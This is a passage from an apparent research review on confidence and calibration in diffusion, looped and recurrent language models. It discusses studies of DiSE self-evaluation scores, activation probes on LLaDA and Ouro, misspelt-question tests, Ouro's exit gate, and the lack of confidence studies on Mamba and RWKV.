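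Calibration also depended on the number of answer options. For left-to-right models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, adding wrong options reduced the calibration error, because confidence fell faster than accuracy. The effect was weaker in larger left-to-right models and in masked models, whose calibration error levelled off after 15 to 20 options. In BERT-base and Qwen3.5 4B, the first few extra options made calibration worse. GPT-2 large had 49% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.33 with five options per question. OPT-6.7B had almost the same accuracy and error on a different dataset with four options. Calibration error therefore depends partly on the test, and researchers should compare architectures only on the same number of options.

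### Scoring a diffusion model's answer by regeneration

A diffusion model might settle "basketball" before "Jordan" in one reply and after it in another. Each order gives a different set of probabilities, so there is no single left-to-right probability to use as confidence. The usual substitute is to hide a random selection of l of the N tokens in the finished text, have the model predict them, and calculate

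(N/l) Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible text)

over the hidden tokens. The result depends heavily on which tokens are hidden, so researchers average many random selections, each of which requires another pass through the network.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, proposed a method that needs only one pass. They give the model its finished text with nothing hidden and read the probability that it assigns to each token at that token's own position. The score, which they call DiSE, is the average log probability over a chosen set of positions U, such as the last ten tokens:

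DiSE(X) = (1/|U|) Σᵢ∈U log p(xᵢ | X)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two chosen tokens, the score is −0.16. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is −0.86.

A diffusion model is trained only to predict hidden tokens, so it has not been taught to copy visible ones. If it did copy them, every text would score close to zero. When the researchers replaced one token in a text with a random one, the original token was still among the model's top five predictions for that position in 89% of 20,000 trials. The prediction therefore depends largely on the surrounding text, and the score measures how well each word fits the rest.

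The researchers had LLaDA-Instruct-8B, a diffusion model, write five answers to each of a set of mathematical problems. Averaged over four datasets and three answer lengths, DiSE separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.573 for the older method, which averages 32 random selections. With the later LLaDA-1.5, the figures were 0.592 and 0.567. DiSE needs less computation than the older method and performs somewhat better, but it still indicates only roughly which answers are right.

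Zhong and colleagues also measured the probability that Llama 3 8B, a left-to-right model, assigned to the same answers, which is close to a comparison with a third-party predictor. Llama's average AUROC for LLaDA-Instruct's answers was 0.578, which seems to give the diffusion model an advantage in assessing its own answers, though in the published figures this advantage depends on answer length. Both methods average 0.63 for answers of 128 tokens, but at 512 tokens DiSE averages 0.66 and Llama 0.53. Llama scored each word using only the text before it, while DiSE used the text on both sides, so the difference may come from the method rather than from privileged access.

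Diffusion models have no agreed measure of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) compared methods on four models and eight datasets, and the best method designed for diffusion varied by model.

### Diffusion models given misspelt questions

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, tested whether a diffusion model becomes less confident when errors in a question make its answers worse. They gave 400 school mathematics problems to LLaDA 8B, first as written and then with some letters swapped. They measured the model's confidence as the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities, each recorded at the step when the model filled in that token.

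The misspellings reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. On the misspelt questions, correct answers had an average confidence only 0.0022 higher than wrong ones. Yet a probe on LLaDA's activations distinguished misspelt from clean questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99.

The probe detected misspellings, but it was little better than chance at predicting which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.533. Yadav and colleagues also trained LLaDA to be less confident where the probe detected errors, but this did not make its confidence significantly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that LLaDA turns a misspelt question into a coherent one and then solves that question consistently. Its confidence would then reflect how well the answer fits the repaired question, which may not be the one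 the user meant to ask.

A second probe, which read the activations at the answer's tokens, predicted correctness better than LLaDA's confidence did (0.665 compared with 0.575). The researchers call this a gap between what the model represents and the confidence it expresses. They found a similar gap in Llama 3 8B, where the probe raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721, so the gap is not specific to diffusion models.

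They argue that misspellings damage the confidence of diffusion models more. The table shows the AUROC of each model's own confidence.

| Model | Type | Clean questions | Misspelt questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3 8B | Left-to-right | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left-to-right | 0.624 | 0.612 |

Both left-to-right models did better than both diffusion models on misspelt questions. But Llama's score fell the most, and the average difference between the two types was slightly smaller on misspelt questions (0.063) than on clean ones (0.068), so these figures don't show that misspellings harm diffusion models in particular. They are also weak evidence of a difference between the architectures, because there were only two models of each type and confidence was calculated in different ways.

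The models differ more strikingly in overconfidence. On misspelt questions, LLaDA's confidence was above 0.95 for 99.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 2.2% for Llama. This difference is less important because rescaling LLaDA's confidence reduced its figure to 0.4% without changing how its answers ranked by confidence.

The correctness probe helped on only five of eleven benchmarks, and on one it did worse than the model's own confidence. In a separate comparison, a probe that read only the question's activations reached 0.647, and adding the answer's activations raised this to 0.720. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard a question is. Checking whether LLaDA gave the same answer in ten further attempts worked much better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.842.

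### Predicting whether Ouro will be right

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, asked whether a looped model's activations reveal early in its reasoning whether its answer will be correct. Kirin tested a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times on each token. The tasks were short logic puzzles. One gives the fact that it is not raining and the rule that it rains if the valve is not closed. Ouro has to decide whether "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown.

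Kirin trained a probe on activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded replies that had already stated an answer. On new puzzles, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities Ouro assigned to its own tokens gave 0.515, close to chance. The test included 412 replies, 45 of which led to wrong answers.

The probe could have succeeded by recognising hard puzzles. Kirin therefore wrote 1,164 more puzzles, all from the two hardest levels, and built a predictor from Ouro's token probabilities and facts about each puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof. These facts included the correct answer, which an outsider would not have for a new puzzle. The predictor reached 0.681 and the probe reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

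Comparing two replies to the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), so it detects something besides difficulty. That information was also in the text, since a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose correctly 75% of the time. These text classifiers serve as third-party predictors, and the activations gave the probe no clear advantage over them on these puzzles.

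The probe may mainly have detected how early a reply reached its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong reply reached its answer first in 78% of pairs. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The same test was inconclusive on a closely related version of Ouro, where the probe chose correctly in 57% of pairs, and on school mathematics problems, where it chose correctly in 53%. Both intervals included 50%. The positive results therefore come from one small model and one type of puzzle.

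In a separate task, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers from public datasets. At an early layer, the probe chose a best answer 40% of the time after Ouro's first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. Looping thus lets researchers see information about answer quality become easier to read as the model reprocesses the text. Such probes also work on models without loops. On another set of answers, they reached 54% on MiniCPM-2B, a standard transformer, and 63% on Ouro. Kirin does not attribute this difference to looping, because the two models were also trained differently. Since Ouro hadn't written these answers, the task is more about the quality of a text than about self-knowledge.

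### Readable by a probe, used by the model

Kirin's probe shows that Ouro's activations contain information about its mistakes, but not that Ouro uses or could report that information. Kirin claims neither, and calls the finding "proto-introspection" for that reason.

Kirin tried to connect the information to Ouro's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. None of the seven ways of choosing the vector, including the direction used by a probe, consistently improved its answers. This doesn't show that Ouro ignores the information, since a model could respond to a sign of likely failure by expressing doubt, even if it couldn't avoid the failure. A more direct test would give Ouro the option to decline and check whether changing the signal changed how often it declined. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar with Gemma 3 27B, and their intervention strongly affected how often it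 declined.

Experiments on ordinary transformers also provide evidence about how internal information reaches a model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research in which a model computed its confidence while writing an answer, stored it at tokens near the answer, and retrieved it when asked for a rating. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama 3 8B initially gave high confidence ratings to its correct answers and many of its wrong ones. After calibration training, it gave many of the wrong answers low ratings, apparently because the training strengthened the connection between its activations and its ratings. A model may therefore have useful information about its errors that it reports only after training.

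Ouro has one component that does act on its internal states. After each loop t, an exit gate computes a probability λₜ of stopping, which gives

pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

as the probability of stopping at exactly that loop. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Their total passes a threshold of 0.5 at the second loop, so the model would use the result from there. Ouro is the only released model that *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) identifies as having a trained gate, code that applies it and loops over all its layers. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), the released code runs every loop anyway, and the gate only selects which loop's result becomes the output.

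The gate resembles the control that Kammerer and Frankish require, because an internal state affects what the model does next. But it doesn't estimate whether the answer is right. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), the gate was trained on how much each extra loop improved the model's predictions. It could therefore correctly stop early on a question that Ouro would get wrong however many loops it ran. When Kirin used the gate to decide which puzzles should get more loops, the results were no better overall than with the same numbers of loops assigned at random.

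Zhong and colleagues wrote a separate program that repeatedly extends LLaDA's answer and keeps an extension only if it raises the DiSE score. This increased LLaDA-Instruct's average accuracy from 52.2% to 53.8%. The network and the program together use a measure of confidence to control their output, but the network alone doesn't.

The confidence measures used by Kissling, Yadav and Zhong and their respective colleagues all come from the probabilities that a model assigns to text. If those probabilities count as outputs, the studies are behavioural tests of whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. They don't test self-report, because none of the researchers asked a model how sure it was. Kissling and colleagues did put phrases such as "I'm 25% confident that" into some statements, but they chose the percentage themselves. The probe results for LLaDA and Ouro don't meet a behavioural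 definition either way. The only behavioural measure in Kirin's 48-token test was Ouro's token confidence, which performed close to chance.

### No confidence tests on Mamba or RWKV

Searches of research preprints found no study that tests whether Mamba or RWKV can predict which of its answers are right. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) includes RWKV, but its figures appear to show task performance after researchers adjust the model's predictions, not whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

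Older evidence comes from recurrent translation systems. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) examined six systems, at least five of which used long short-term memory networks, and found five of the six overconfident. In the most confident group of predictions from an English–Vietnamese system, average confidence was 98% and accuracy was 82%. These results show that a recurrent model can be overconfident, but they provide little evidence about whether a modern one can recognise gaps in its factual knowledge.

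The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Mamba and RWKV predict text from left to right, so researchers could use Kissling and colleagues' scoring unchanged. The closely matched Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models that Michaelov and colleagues compared would be good candidates.
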